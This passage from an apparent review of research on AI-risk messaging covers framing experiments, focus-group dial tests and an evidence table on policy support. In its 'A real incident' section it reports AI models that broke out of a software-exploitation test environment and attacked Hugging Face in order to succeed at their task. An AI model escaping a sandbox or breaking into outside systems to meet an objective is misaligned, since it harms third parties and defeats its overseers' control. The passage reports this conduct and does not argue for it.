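| More policy support than after unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but changed policy views far more for satellites. This casts some doubt on the theory that extinction warnings fail mainly because they feel remote, since people can come to feel closer to an issue without changing their minds about what to do.

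Prior knowledge probably explains part of the difference. In the science experiment, support among people who knew little about the subject rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to those who read the expert's story, while support among people who knew more hardly changed. Science funding is also a more partisan issue in the United States than satellite security. But Ashkinaze and colleagues switched from two policy questions to seven sliders designed to detect smaller shifts between the experiments, so the change in measurement may explain some of the difference.

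Nobody knows whether AI risk would resemble satellites or science funding. In 2024 it might have been more like satellites. By the autumn of 2026, with the president calling extinction fears a hoax and senators from his own party disagreeing, it was probably becoming more like science funding. An AI company could also use the same method as easily as people who want to warn the public, for example by helping someone write a story about how AI cured their mother.

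### A real incident

In July 2026, campaigners got a real incident to use as a warning. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, and on July 21 OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it. The immediate damage was limited, but many people called the incident a "warning shot", and observers told Booth it was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

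In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward disputes that the agent had "gone rogue". He says it had a task and cheated. That is still worrying, because breaking into another company to do well in a test is a small example of what Russell and Soares worry about, an AI that pursues its objective without regard for anything else.

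The research firm Engagious then tested the story on voters. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

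In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident at Hugging Face. Participants who might have dismissed catastrophe as scaremongering now took it seriously, and many were horrified. Most had never heard of the incident, though it had been in the news for weeks.

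The comparison isn't a proper experiment. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it doesn't say how many people took part. Any of the changes could have helped, or the second groups may have been easier to persuade. Still, the explanation is believable, because an executive who warns about his own product might be boasting or trying to influence the rules, whereas a break-in has a victim and a police report.

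The appeal to expert opinion also did worst in the AI Impacts poll, but neither result shows that authority never works.

In the focus groups, the message "AI is making people dumber" didn't persuade participants, because those who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. That fits the board-game experiment, in which people who had practised with an AI overestimated how well they did without it. If people have trouble noticing their own loss of skill, those Carr warns about will be hard to convince. Focus group participants were, however, widely concerned about what AI does to children's education and development.

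"AI is dehumanizing" did much better, slightly more so with liberals. It is the closest thing to a test of a message about identity harm, but "dehumanizing" is vague enough to fit almost anyone's concerns. One listener might think of Vallor's mirror, another of a teenager dating a chatbot, and another of trying to reach a human at the bank.

Engagious asked about six policies:

1. Tests of AI systems for risks by the Department of Energy
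2. A duty on AI companies to report worrying incidents
3. A "kill switch" for use in a crisis
4. Tighter export controls on AI chips
5. Freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
6. More say for citizens over data centres

Participants in the first round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so the Hugging Face story has little room to increase support. The story could still matter a great deal if it makes people care more about the policies when they vote, but focus groups can't measure that.

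Support also depended on how the script described government. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

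Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then telling the Hugging Face story, then discussing future catastrophe, and ending with the policies. Trippenbach's team also advises starting with harms people already know about. Neither has compared this order with any other, so nobody knows whether a book that opened with extinction would do worse.

### What remains untested

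Researchers haven't separately tested how most of the harms described in popular books affect support for policy. Bottan and Preuss (2026) may soon fill one gap with *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June 2026 with a planned 1,500 participants. Each participant would watch a video on how technology can replace workers, how it can make workers more productive or, in the control group, an unrelated idea in economics. The outcomes include support for redistribution and for regulating AI. Before some questions on wealth and taxes, a random half would also read that AI may enrich people who own businesses, software and data centres, and that such ownership is already concentrated among the wealthy. This comes close to testing warnings about concentrated power, but the registration lists no results yet.

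In the table, "strong" means a large randomised experiment with a clear result, and a dash means that no experiment seems to have tested how that framing alone affects that outcome.

| Framing | Policy or action | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, children | Choosing the most compelling message | First and second of six themes | Strong for the ranking only |
| Extinction | Choosing the most compelling message | Last of six themes | Strong for the ranking only |
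| Catastrophe, fearful or hopeful tone | A federal AI agency | Support rises; no clear difference between tones | Weak: one student experiment |
| Catastrophe, fearful tone | A six-month pause | Support rises, more than with a hopeful tone | Weak: the same experiment |
| Catastrophe, fearful or hopeful tone | Intending to read or talk about AI risk | Small rise | Weak: intentions only |
| Extinction | An indefinite ban by treaty | – | None |
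| Job losses across the economy | Government intervention in general | Up 6.7 points, with no sign of it two months later | Strong for the immediate effect |
| Job losses across the economy | A tax on robots | Up about 2 points | Moderate |
| Job losses across the economy | Limits on technology companies | Up about 2.5 points, but an optimistic speech did the same | Weak as evidence for the warning |
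| Job losses across the economy | Saying one would sign a petition | No clear change | Strong that any effect is small |
| Job losses across the economy | Actually signing | Unknown, as signatures can't be matched to speeches | None |
| AI doing the person's own work | Automation tax, AI regulation | Support shifts | Moderate: one unpublished study |
| AI doing the person's own work | Redistribution | No change | Moderate: the same study |
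| Harm to children | Safety tests, audits or age limits | – | None |
| Deskilling ("dumber") | Liking the message | Fell flat, except about children | Weak: focus groups |
| Deskilling | Any policy | – | None |
| Identity harm ("dehumanizing") | Liking the message | Did better than "dumber" | Weak: focus groups |
| Identity harm | Any policy | – | None |
| Concentrated ownership of AI | Taxes on wealth and capital | Awaiting results | None yet |
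| A real incident | Finding catastrophe plausible | More convincing than executives' warnings | Weak: focus groups |
| A real incident | Any policy or action | – | None |
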